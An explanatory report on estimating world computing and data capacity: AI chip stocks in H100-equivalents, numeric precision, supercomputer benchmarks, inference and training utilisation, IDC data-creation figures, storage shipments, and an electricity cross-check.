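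The stock can also grow at a different rate from sales. In the January table, total capacity rose 3.3-fold, from 5.0 million H100e at the end of September 2024 to 16.5 million a year later, while quarterly sales rose 2.9-fold. After a surge in sales, the stock grows faster than sales for a while because it started so small. Adding expected future sales to the current total is therefore a better way to project the stock than applying either growth rate to it.

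The choice of companies and years matters as much as the method. An older Epoch AI series, which covered only Nvidia, showed growth of 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The October 2026 analysis also found hints that growth was still slowing, but they weren't statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that they could reflect a lull between generations of chips. A count based on revenue misses a new chip until its sales are recorded. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but hadn't recorded any revenue from it by the end of July.

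### What the count leaves out

The total leaves out several designers of AI chips. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. Epoch AI doubts that Intel met this target, which would have added about 1 percent to the total. The total also excludes chips from Microsoft and from smaller companies such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI believes that all of these together make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, partly because of data on the supply of components and partly because it would have heard of any other designer as large as AMD.

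Epoch AI also leaves out some chips from the companies it covers. It has no estimate for Amazon's Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, and it omits Nvidia's chips for gaming, professional graphics and cars. Close to 90 percent of Nvidia's recent revenue came from data centres, but revenue is a poor guide to the capacity of the rest, because gaming chips sell for much less than data-centre chips.

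Phones, personal computers and ordinary servers are the largest omission. Epoch AI argues that consumer devices matter little for AI, because they are poorly suited to the work and AI chips already account for a sizeable share of the world's semiconductor revenue. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a count of AI hardware, but the result is not a total for all computing, since the world's phones may have as much capacity as its AI chips.

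The total still includes chips that have failed or been scrapped, but they hardly affect it. In the January table, chips sold before 2024 add up to 1.6 million H100e. If all of them had stopped working, the total of 20 million for the end of 2025 would fall by 8 percent.

The delay between sale and use has a larger effect, and it varies between chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it was getting some hardware running within weeks. Nvidia may record a sale before delivery, when a chip goes to a server builder. Amazon's word "landed" could mean delivered or in operation, and Epoch AI's estimates for Google count chips that Broadcom has made. The total therefore combines chips at different stages between the factory and the data centre. The estimates of 12 to 16 million H100e running at the end of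 2025 apply a single delay to all of them, which can only be approximate.

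## Converting rated speed into work done

The H100-equivalent is based on the H100's peak 8-bit rate, but the chip also has peak rates for other number formats. Multiplying the 20 million H100e by each of these rates gives totals that are all correct but differ more than a hundredfold.

### One chip, many ratings

The data sheet from NVIDIA (2023) gives these rates for the standard version of the H100, in trillions of operations per second. The last column is the dense rate multiplied by 20 million H100e, the stock sold by the end of 2025.

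| Type of number | Dense rate | "Sparse" rate | 20 million H100e (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, ordinary circuits | 34 | None | 0.7 × 10^21 |
| 64-bit, matrix circuits | 67 | None | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 67 | None | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| TF32, matrix circuits | 495 | 989 | 9.9 × 10^21 |
| 16-bit, matrix circuits | 990 | 1,979 | 20 × 10^21 |
| 8-bit, matrix circuits | 1,979 | 3,958 | 40 × 10^21 |

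The matrix circuits multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which is most of the work in AI. In the TF32 format, the chip gives up some precision for speed by rounding 32-bit inputs to 19 bits before multiplying them. "The 32-bit rate" of an H100 can therefore mean either 67 trillion operations per second at full 32-bit precision or 495 trillion in TF32.

The sparse rates apply only when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a model are zero, which lets the chip skip half the multiplications. Developers have to prune a model to fit this pattern. For the lower precisions, Nvidia prints only the sparse rates and states the condition in a footnote, so anyone copying from the data sheet has to halve them to get the rates for models that don't fit the pattern.

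Resellers also introduce errors when they copy Nvidia's figures. PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a page for a slower version of the chip, includes the footnote but gives the TF32 rate as 51 trillion, while Nvidia gives 756 trillion for that version. PNY probably repeated the number from the line above.

The last column of the table treats the whole stock as H100s, but an H100e is defined only by its 8-bit rate. Google's TPUs, for instance, have no 64-bit circuits, so the 64-bit totals are upper limits. At 4 bits, which the H100 doesn't support, the newer chips are faster than the table suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of its GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025. A GB200 rack performs 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and a GB300 rack 1,080 quadrillion, so together the racks come to 4.2 × 10^22 operations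 per second. That is slightly more than the 8-bit rate of the entire world stock, although these racks made up only about 40 percent of it.

### Why instructions and hashes don't convert

All the rates in the table at least count the same kind of step, a multiplication or an addition. The ratio of instructions to FLOPs depends on both the chip and the program, because many instructions involve no FLOPs, while a single instruction to an H100's matrix circuits starts thousands of them.

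Bitcoin-mining machines are an extreme case because their capacity in FLOP/s is zero. They compute hashes, which are short codes that a fixed procedure produces from a block of data. Each hash takes several thousand simple steps on whole numbers and no floating-point arithmetic, and the machines can't run any other program. One could calculate how many operations a general-purpose computer would need to compute the same hashes, but adding that figure to a world total would include computing power that nobody could use for anything else.

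### The TOP500 list

The best-known official speeds come from TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. Its main test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), has each machine solve a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The 500 machines on the November 2026 list reached a combined 19.57 EFLOP/s (1 EFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s), according to 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, on the Chinese news site Guancha.

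HPL is a measured speed, but an easy one to reach. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the list, scored 2.198 EFLOP/s, about 80 percent of its theoretical peak of 2.736, according to TOP500's *LineShine debuts No. 1* (2026). Two other tests show how much the task matters. HPL-MxP solves a similar problem but does most of the work at lower precision. In HPCG, most of the coefficients in the equations are zero, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, has results on all three:

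| Test | El Capitan's speed (EFLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| HPL-MxP, mixed precision | 16.7 |
| HPL, 64-bit | 1.809 |
| HPCG, 64-bit with heavy memory use | 0.0174 |

The first result is 960 times the last. There is also no fixed factor for converting results on one test into results on another. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) ranks the Japanese machine Fugaku second on the HPCG test, although it was seventh on HPL.

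The mixed-precision score comes from Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian report that also gives LineShine's HPL speed as 2,198 EFLOP/s. That figure is missing a decimal point, since it would make LineShine more than 100 times as fast as the entire Top500 list combined.

翁 cites both the list's 19.57 EFLOP/s and Epoch AI's total of more than 15 million H100s, without converting either. Multiplying the number of H100s by their 8-bit rate makes AI chips appear to have 1,500 times the capacity of the world's top supercomputers, mostly because the two figures use different precisions.

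| 15 million H100e, measured as | EFLOP/s | Multiple of the TOP500 total |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak | 29,700 | 1,500 |
| 64-bit peak, matrix circuits | 1,000 | 51 |
| 80 percent of 64-bit peak, as LineShine achieved on HPL | 800 | 41 |

Even 41 is too high for 64-bit work, because many of the chips aren't H100s and handle 64-bit work poorly or not at all. The 15 million figure is also an older count of chips sold, although 翁 describes those chips as currently deployed.

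The two totals also overlap. El Capitan accounts for 9 percent of the TOP500 total and about 0.2 percent of the H100e stock. It has about 45,000 of AMD's MI300A chips, each counted as 0.99 of an H100 in the table behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. LineShine accounts for 11 percent of the TOP500 total but none of the H100e stock, because it has no AI accelerators.

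Growth in the list also doesn't show how fast computing is growing. The list's total speed rose 4.4 percent in the six months to November 2026, and 27 of the 500 machines were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes this to AI data centres taking the new hardware.

### National totals

China also publishes national totals in EFLOP/s, but they are harder to compare because their precision and scope vary. The industry ministry's figure of 197 EFLOP/s for 2023 was quoted without a precision, while CAICT's 435 EFLOP/s for the same year belongs to a series that includes AI chips and has used 32-bit arithmetic.

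CAICT put the world total for 2023 at about 1,400 EFLOP/s. Epoch AI counted AI chips worth 1.6 million H100e sold by the end of that year, or 3,200 EFLOP/s at 8 bits. Comparing these figures without conversion would give AI chips more than twice the capacity of a world total that already included them. The same chips provide 107 EFLOP/s on ordinary 32-bit circuits, or 8 percent of CAICT's total, and about 790 EFLOP/s on matrix circuits with TF32, or 57 percent. A total labeled "32-bit" can therefore be ambiguous by a factor of seven.

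China's share of the world's computing depends just as much on what the total includes. It was 31 percent in CAICT's count for 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 at about 10 percent and the United States' at 72 percent. 新华网's *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首* (2026) counts 18 Chinese machines on the latest TOP500 list, or 3.6 percent, against 163 American ones. CAICT's figure is the highest partly because it includes ordinary servers, which China has plenty of, while American export controls restrict China's access to the best AI chips.

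The American figure of 72 percent is about where the chips are, not who controls them. It is easy to confuse with an Epoch AI figure that 翁 also cites, that five American cloud companies controlled 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### Why chips run below their peak

Even at the right precision, a peak rate is only what the arithmetic circuits could do if data always arrived in time. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. To keep the circuits busy, it has to perform about 590 operations for each byte it reads.

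A chip running a language model for a single user can reach at most 0.3 percent of its peak rate. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set in training. It uses each 8-bit weight for only one multiplication and one addition. If the chip serves many users at once, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. It would need about 300 users to run its circuits at full speed.

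Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis applies this reasoning to a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. It assumes that arithmetic and memory traffic can overlap, so each stage takes as long as the slower of the two:

time = max(arithmetic time, memory time)

In the example, every user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The rack can process all the input tokens in parallel, which takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user and hardly any memory traffic. Writing the answers takes mostly memory traffic. Reading the 500 gigabytes of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds for each token, or 868 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens. Each user adds about half a millisecond for reading back the stored results of earlier text. With 100 users, the memory is busy for 918 milliseconds and the arithmetic circuits for at most 50, or about 5 percent of the time.

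Operators can use the idle circuits to process the next users' input while current answers are still being generated. With 100 users, this raises utilization to about 16 percent. Full utilization requires about 870 users, or 130 if each request has 25,000 tokens of input.

Real racks fall short of this model as well. Epoch AI fitted a similar model to 111 test runs on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic rate and 30 percent of their peak memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30 percent also covers time the chips spend sending data to one another, which the model doesn't separate out. These losses cut the rack's output from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

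With the same adjustments, all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. Much of this fortyfold difference comes from counting only output tokens. If input tokens are included, the capacity is 180 billion tokens per second for the short requests and 65 billion for the long ones, less than a threefold difference.

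Test runs also leave out the hours when a machine has too few users. An estimate from the newsletter Exponential View, cited by Epoch AI, gives a rough idea of how large this loss could be. It puts the total for all providers at about 5 billion tokens per second, which is 3 to 8 percent of what these racks could handle with Kimi K2.6. A lack of users explains at most part of the gap, because many of the chips were still awaiting installation, others were training models, and some providers run models that need far more arithmetic per token. Token traffic was also growing about tenfold a year, so the percentage would soon be out of date.

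### Measuring capacity for inference

Since memory so often sets the limit, two chips with the same H100e rating can run models at very different speeds. The H200 has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100 but larger and faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, a page from the investment firm Wing VC, puts the H200's output at up to 1.9 times the H100's on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The H200's memory is only about 1.4 times as fast, so some of the gain must come from the extra capacity, which lets the chip serve more users at once.

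The difference is especially important for agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. Each step sends back nearly all of the earlier text, so providers save time by storing the results of processing it. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* reports that these stored results fill the chips' fast memory and spill over into slower memory, and that they have to move quickly between chips when another part of the system takes over the conversation.

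Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index to capture such differences. The index rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s. Li (2026) introduced it on 9 November in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Nine days later, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with the chip sales data and reported that capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

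Dividing one by the other shows that the average H100e became 1.8 times as useful for running agents in a year. Faster memory probably explains only a small part of that gain. In its May analysis, Epoch AI estimated that total memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing capacity 3.4-fold, a ratio of 1.2. If that ratio still held, the remaining factor of about 1.5 would have to come from larger memories, faster links between chips, and whatever else the index includes.

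The May analysis found instead that request length made little difference to growth and that inference capacity should grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with computing capacity. Its model had no separate term for communication between chips, which may be why it missed the larger gain. The newer figure is better for agents, but it would be a mistake to apply it to training or short requests, where arithmetic is more often the limit.

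### How long a training run would take

Training uses a chip's arithmetic circuits more fully than generating text does, because the chip can process many tokens each time it reads the model's weights. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 8,000 to 16,000 H100s in 2024, it achieved 38 to 43 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. This measure of utilisation counts only the operations the model requires, so repeating a calculation to save memory doesn't raise the percentage.

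A utilisation figure is also ambiguous unless it states which peak rate it is a percentage of. An H100 doing 400 trillion useful operations per second is running at 40 percent of its dense 16-bit rate, 20 percent of its dense 8-bit rate and 10 percent of its sparse 8-bit rate. If a 40 percent figure came from 16-bit training, multiplying it by an H100e total expressed in dense 8-bit operations would overstate the work done by a factor of two.

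OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the largest models of 2026, took an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The whole stock of 20 million H100e has a 16-bit peak of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so the shortest possible time is

9.4 × 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^22) = 47,000 seconds, or 13 hours.

At 40 percent utilisation, the run would take 33 hours. But no developer has access to the whole stock, and developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. The table shows how long it would take with more realistic amounts of hardware. The smallest amount is Epoch AI's estimate for a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

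| Hardware | At 16-bit peak | At 40 percent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e | 13 hours | 33 hours |
| 1 million H100e | 11 days | 27 days |
| 700,000 H100e | 16 days | 39 days |

Training at 8 bits could at best halve these times. Developers usually keep some steps at higher precision, and communication between chips doesn't speed up in proportion, so the real saving would be smaller.

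The calculation shows how long the hardware would need to perform a given number of operations, but the number of operations needed for a given result keeps falling. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has dropped 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Better hardware can explain only a little of that, since the average AI chip's performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. Most of the rest must come from more efficient software, price competition, and smaller models that match older, larger ones. Twenty million H100e in 2025 could therefore do far more than the same total could have done with 2022's models and software.

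More efficient software sometimes performs more operations. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. The arithmetic for wrong guesses is wasted, but Epoch AI estimates that the technique still raises total output 1.6 to 2 times. Kimi K2.6 also compresses the stored results of earlier text, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic in one part of the model but greatly reduces memory traffic. Both techniques use circuits that would otherwise be idle, waiting for data. A chip can therefore run closer to its peak rate while wasting some of the extra arithmetic, so for inference, tokens per second are a better measure of useful work than the share of peak FLOP/s.

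## Measuring how much data the world stores

A figure for "the world's data" may mean the data created or copied in a year, the new part of that data, the data people keep, or the capacity to store it. Suppose someone films a 100-megabyte video on a phone and backs it up online, and ten relatives stream it. Together, the devices involved have created or copied 1,200 megabytes, of which 100 are new. After the streams end, 200 megabytes remain, on a phone and a server with room for far more.

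The differences are just as large worldwide. The world created or copied about 218 zettabytes of data in 2025, but all its disks, flash chips and tapes could hold only 10 to 12 zettabytes at the end of that year.

### Original information and room for copies

Peter Lyman, Hal Varian and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to count only original information. They estimated that the world produced 2 to 3 exabytes of it in 1999 and 5.4 exabytes in 2002. Hilbert and López counted storage capacity instead, so a thousand DVDs of the same film count a thousand times. They estimated that the world could store 2.6 exabytes in 1986, 54 in 2000 and 309 in 2007, an increase of about 25 percent a year. They first published a 2007 figure of 295 exabytes, which Hilbert gives in Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps*.

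Storage capacity was growing by about 24 percent a year, so it rose by roughly 10 exabytes in 2000. That is three to five times the 2 to 3 exabytes of original information in the Berkeley figure for 1999, though some of the capacity was unused. Dividing the full 54 exabytes of capacity in 2000 by the Berkeley figure gives about 20 bytes for every original byte, but this compares total capacity with a single year's new information.

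The two methods also give different shares to each storage medium. Film held 7.7 percent of the original information in the Berkeley count but 0.64 percent of the capacity in 2000, because people mainly used it to capture new pictures. Optical discs held 0.002 percent of the original information but 10.5 percent of the capacity, because most were backups or copies for sale.

### Optimally compressed bytes

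Hilbert and López's unit adjusts for compression, which removes data that a program can reconstruct from the rest of the file. Two successive frames of a video are usually almost identical, so a compressed file only has to record the changes. The unit is based on the work of Claude Shannon, who in 1948 defined information as whatever reduces the receiver's uncertainty. One bit halves that uncertainty. Repeating a frame adds data but no information, because the receiver's uncertainty stays the same.

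Nobody can measure the information in every file, so Hilbert and López used typical compression rates for text, sound, images and video. Their reference is the best compression available in 2007, including methods that discard details too small for people to notice. The conversion is

optimally compressed bytes = hardware bytes × compression in use ÷ best compression of 2007

Their example is a megabyte of hardware that holds video:

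| Year | Usual format | Compression | Optimally compressed megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | None | 1:1 | 0.0167 |
| 1993 | Cinepak | 20:1 | 0.33 |
| 2000 | MPEG-1 | 27:1 | 0.45 |
| 2007 | MPEG-4 | 60:1 | 1 |

Better compression let a megabyte hold 60 times as much video in 2007 as in 1986, which is growth of 22 percent a year without any new hardware. If hardware capacity had grown 25 percent a year over the same period, the amount of video it could hold would have grown 52 percent a year. The gains from compression were uneven, at 53 percent a year up to 1993, 4 percent a year from then to 2000, and 12 percent a year after that. A series that adjusts for compression can therefore speed up or slow down while hardware sales grow steadily.

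Hilbert and López estimate that, for the mix of content on the internet, a connection of a given speed carried three times as much information in 2007 as in 1986, an increase of about 5 percent a year. The increase was largest for video.

The mix of content also affects the total, as another of their examples shows. A device has two units of hardware, one full of uncompressed images and the other of text compressed 2:1, so it holds 3 units of information. A year later there are two devices with six units of hardware each. Images now fill two-thirds of the space and compress 11:1, while text compresses 5:1. The total is 8 × 11 + 4 × 5 = 108 units, or 36 times as much information on six times as much hardware. If images had still filled only half the space, the total would have been 96 units.

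This method requires researchers to know what kinds of content people stored in each year and which programs they used to compress it. These statistics are scarce and unreliable, so Hilbert and López made estimates for only 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. The seven-year gaps are long enough for new formats to have taken over. Four evenly spaced years also give three periods of growth, the minimum for telling whether growth is linear, exponential or levelling off.

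The unit depends on its reference year. If a later format halved the size of all video, the video totals for 1986 and 2007 would both halve. Video's growth rate would stay the same, but overall growth would change because video would make up a smaller share of the total. The unit also doesn't measure how useful the content is. By this measure, a minute of television contains as much information as 8 to 19 million written words.

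### IDC's count of data created

Most of the recent figures for the world's data come from IDC, a market research company. Its Global DataSphere measures how much new data is "created, captured, and replicated" in a year, in IDC's 2021 wording. The description in IDC (2025) also includes data "consumed".

The newest figures come from *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, a presentation by IDC's chief executive, Larini (2026). He gives 6.9 petabytes per second for 2025 and forecasts 17.1 for 2029. Over a full year, those rates come to 218 and 539 zettabytes, which implies growth of about 25 percent a year.

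In 2018, IDC forecast growth from 33 zettabytes that year to 175 in 2025. Its latest figure for 2025 is 24 percent higher, though the broader definition may account for some of the increase. The latest figure is also an estimate, published in May 2025, and there is no measured total to check either one against.

IDC's 2018 forecast of 175 zettabytes by 2025 implied growth of 27 percent a year. Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says* reported 61 percent a year, which would have produced 925 zettabytes by 2025.

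Companies that sell storage paid for much of the publicity. The disk maker Seagate sponsored the 2018 white paper and another in October 2025, IDC's *Content Creation in the Age of Generative AI* (2025). EMC, which sold storage systems, sponsored an IDC estimate in 2008. In 2026, according to ChannelLife New Zealand, the disk maker WD published an IDC survey in which 94.7 percent of organisations said AI had led them to store more data. These sponsors benefit when customers expect a large increase in data, which is a reason for caution, although IDC's own later count showed that the 175-zettabyte figure was too low.

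News reports often present the DataSphere as data in storage. Enterprise Storage Forum's *Worldwide Data Will Surge to 163 Zettabytes by 2025* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the forecast, says that the world "tucked 16 zettabytes" into its devices and data centres in 2016, but all the hard disks and flash shipped from 2008 to 2016 had room for only 4 zettabytes. Computer Weekly's *Data volumes set to hit 175ZB with a tectonic shift* likewise says that public clouds would store half of the 175 zettabytes.

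### An estimate from shipments

Shipments of disks, flash and tape provide a separate estimate of storage capacity. The disk and flash figures in the table come from Lauhoff and Decad for 2021 to 2023 and from Lauhoff and Shahidi for the last two years. The tape figures have to be converted because the LTO Program, the makers' group, assumes that customers compress their data, normally by a factor of 2.5. It reports 176.5 exabytes for 2024, but the tapes hold 71 exabytes without compression. StorageReview's *LTO Tape Shipments Up 57% in Q1 2026* (2026) gives 160.3 exabytes for 2025, or 64 without compression.

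| Exabytes shipped | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 1,418 | 1,233 | 830 | 1,230 | 1,645 | 6,356 |
| Flash | 598 | 631 | 779 | 867 | 1,000 | 3,875 |
| Tape, before compression | 59 | 59 | 61 | 71 | 64 | 314 |
| Total | 2,075 | 1,923 | 1,670 | 2,168 | 2,709 | 10,545 |

If devices last five years, the world could store 10.5 zettabytes at the end of 2025. A three-year life gives 6.5 zettabytes and a six-year life gives 12.2. Shipments have grown about 15 percent a year since 2012. At that rate, the stock formula gives a five-year total of 3.84 times the latest year's shipments, or 10.4 zettabytes. The close match with 10.5 is partly luck, because strong sales in 2021 and 2022 offset weak sales in the next two years. For a three-year life, the formula is 8 percent too high.

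The shipment data also contain errors. A summary slide from Lauhoff and Decad gives 1,230 exabytes of hard disks for 2023, but their detailed table gives 830. The table is probably right, since revenue of about $13 billion at $15.80 a terabyte comes to 820 exabytes. For 2021, the research firm Trendfocus counted 1,338 exabytes of disks, 6 percent less than the figure above, according to StorageNewsletter's *HDD Shipments Perfectly Flat Y/Y in 2021 at 259 Million Units* (2022). ITCandor's total of 1.4 zettabytes for 2025 also looks too low, since disks alone nearly reached that in 2021 by Trendfocus's count.

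IDC's own estimates of installed storage, which it calls the StorageSphere, help to settle how long storage devices stay in use. IDC (2020) put the installed base at 6.8 zettabytes for 2020, and IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2022–2026* put it at 7.9 for 2021. Adding up shipments gives 6.2 and 7.4 zettabytes for those years with a five-year life, and 6.9 and 8.2 with a six-year life. A life of five to six years therefore fits IDC's figures and would put the total for the end of 2025 between 10.5 and 12.2 zettabytes. IDC also defines its installed base as several years of new capacity minus retired devices, so the match is better evidence for the lifetime than for the accuracy of the shipment data.

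An estimate of business storage alone is also compatible with the five-year sum for all devices. Monroe (2025), in *Like Nothing We've Ever Seen Before*, assumes that companies replace storage every five years. He estimates that storage for rarely used data held 4.7 zettabytes in 2024, about 70 percent of the business total, which implies a total of about 6.7 zettabytes. He counts tape at its compressed capacity, and without compression the total is roughly 6.1. Subtracting this from the five-year sum of 9.5 zettabytes at the end of 2024 leaves about 3.4 for personal computers, phones and other devices.

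Flash shipments suggest that a share of this size is reasonable. *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) notes that shipments of solid-state drives held only about 30 percent as many bits in total as shipments of hard disks. That comes to about 370 exabytes in 2024, less than half of all flash shipped. Much of the rest went into phones, memory cards and similar products.

### Why creation and storage diverge

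IDC's older forecasts were too low for data created and too high for storage. The last column uses IDC's latest DataSphere figure for the first two rows. The other rows are based on shipments, assuming a service life of five to six years.

| Forecast | Zettabytes expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Data created in 2025 (made in 2017) | 163 | 218 |
| Data created in 2025 (made in 2018) | 175 | 218 |
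| Installed storage in 2023 (made in 2019) | 11.7 | 8.8 to 10.0 |
| Installed storage in 2024 (made in 2020) | 13.2 | 9.5 to 10.9 |

The figure of 11.7 zettabytes comes from StorageNewsletter's *Storage Capacity More Than Doubling WW by 2023 at 12ZB* (2019). The same site's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020) reports IDC's forecast that 8.9 zettabytes of data would fill 67.5 percent of the capacity, which implies the other figure, 13.2 zettabytes.

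Growth in data creation is evidently a poor guide to demand for storage, because people keep little of what they create. FutureCIO's *IDC calls for more storage to store data* gives IDC's estimate that the world created or copied 64.2 zettabytes in 2020 and kept less than 2 percent of it into 2021. The rest was for immediate use, such as streaming, or was stored temporarily until newer data replaced it.

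The share of data kept can hardly have been much larger in 2025, given how much storage was shipped. If buyers had filled every new device with that year's data, they could have kept only 2.7 of the 218 zettabytes created, or 1.2 percent. Some new devices replaced old ones, so total capacity rose by only about 1 zettabyte, assuming a five-year life. Anything kept beyond 0.5 percent therefore had to go into space that was already empty or that users had cleared. At the 2025 rate of data creation, all the storage in use at the end of the year would have filled up in 18 to 20 days if it had started empty.

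Removing copies wouldn't close the gap. Larini says only a tenth of the data generated is original, but a tenth of 218 zettabytes is still eight times the capacity shipped in 2025, so most original data must disappear too. Cost is one reason. In 2021 IDC said organisations were reluctant to keep data longer until they had evidence that analysing it paid off.

### How full the disks are, and how many copies they hold

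Storage capacity is only an upper limit on the amount of data stored. Hilbert and López had no reliable statistics on how full the world's disks were, so they reported only capacity. IDC's 2020 figures imply that storage was about 60 percent full in 2019 and was expected to be 67.5 percent full in 2024. Applying these percentages to a capacity of 10.5 to 12.2 zettabytes gives 6 to 8 zettabytes of data stored at the end of 2025.

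That range is less certain than it looks because IDC expected more storage capacity in 2024 than shipments support. If its forecast of 8.9 zettabytes of stored data was right, storage was 82 to 94 percent full that year. If its forecast of the percentage of capacity in use was right instead, the world held only 6.4 to 7.4 zettabytes.

The number of copies is even harder to estimate. Monroe leaves out consumer devices, such as phones and home computers, partly on the grounds that companies' data centres already hold backups of most of the data on them. Larini's figure of one in ten can't be used to estimate how much stored data is duplicated, because it describes data as people create it, and they may keep originals more often than copies.

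Hilbert and López propose a thought experiment to define "unique information" exactly. All the world's files sit on one giant disk, and a program compresses them together. Ordinary compression looks for repetition inside each file, so two copies of a film take up twice the space. This program would keep the first copy and replace the second with a short instruction to repeat it. It would do the same for a paragraph pasted into another document or a passage of music shared by two songs. The total size after compression would be the amount of unique information in the world, and repeating the exercise a year later would show how much was new.

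This method would use a program to identify original content, whereas the Berkeley researchers had to judge which kinds counted as original. No such program exists, and a perfect one is impossible because no general procedure can find the shortest possible description of every file. Any result would therefore be an upper limit that a better program might lower. Encryption would also inflate the result, since two copies of a film encrypted with different keys share no visible pattern. If people deleted original files during the year, the compressed disk could shrink even as they created new ones.

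## Checking a total and stating its error

Agreement between two estimates, such as the shipment total and IDC's installed base for storage, means more when they start from different data. Four steps work for any total:

1. Establish its scope, date and unit. For AI chips, the date alone can matter more than the estimation error. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for sales that Epoch AI reports, a total that is six months old is too low by a factor of 1.6. Mistaking the precision can be worse still.
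2. Find a second route to the same quantity that uses different inputs.
3. Combine the errors in the inputs.
4. State the result as a range, and list what it leaves out.

Epoch AI's total of 20 million H100e for AI chips sold by the end of 2025 is a good test case because it can be checked against electricity use, factory output and satellite images.

### The electricity check

Epoch AI estimates power demand by multiplying the number of chips of each model by the most power that model can draw continuously, then multiplying by 2.5 to allow for the rest of the servers, networking, cooling and power supply. For all chips sold by the end of 2025, this gives about 30 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts), including 12 GW for the chips themselves. The Decoder's January 2026 figure of "over 10 gigawatts" was probably for the chips alone, since 15 million H100s at 700 watts each would draw 10.5 GW.

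The multiplier could be lower, since Epoch AI also uses a rule of thumb that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. Its model of individual data centres suggests why the two figures differ. Servers and networking bring the total to 1.74 times the chips' power. Cooling and other losses multiply that by 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere, for a total of 2.1 to 2.4. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) likewise puts the chips' share of an AI data centre's power at less than half.

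Electricity statistics measure the energy used over a year, so the 30 GW needs further adjustment. The calculation below assumes that the chips' total power doubled during 2025 and that each chip took three months to install. It also uses Epoch AI's estimate that AI data centres draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Rated power of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 12 GW |
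| With overheads (2 to 2.5 times) | 24 to 30 GW |
| Average in operation during 2025 (61 percent of that) | 15 to 18 GW |
| Average draw (60 to 80 percent of capacity) | 9 to 15 GW |
| Energy over 8,760 hours | 77 to 128 TWh |

(A terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a trillion watt-hours.)

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the standard estimates of how much electricity data centres use. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts all data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17 percent, and reports that consumption at AI-focused centres grew 50 percent. *Energy demand from AI*, also from the IEA, gives 415 TWh for 2024, so the total rose by 70 TWh. If other data centres didn't cut their consumption, the AI-focused ones added at most 70 TWh. A 50 percent increase is a third of the new level, so they used at most 210 TWh in 2025. The IEA projects that they will triple their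 consumption to about 465 TWh by 2030, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025.

The AI chip count passes this check, with an estimate somewhat below the IEA's. Without the adjustments, a reasonable count would have looked wrong, because running 30 GW all year would have taken 263 TWh, which is above even the upper limit. Ordinary equipment in the same buildings could plausibly account for the remaining gap of 55 TWh. If AI chips doubled their consumption to about 100 TWh, they added 50 TWh, which is almost exactly the growth the IEA's figures imply for AI-focused centres, so the ordinary equipment's consumption would have grown little.

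This check is fairly independent, but the IEA models electricity consumption from industry data on server shipments rather than metering it. The agency acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" even about present use. The check also tests only power draw. If Epoch AI mistook one chip for another that draws the same power but runs three times as fast, the electricity estimate wouldn't change.

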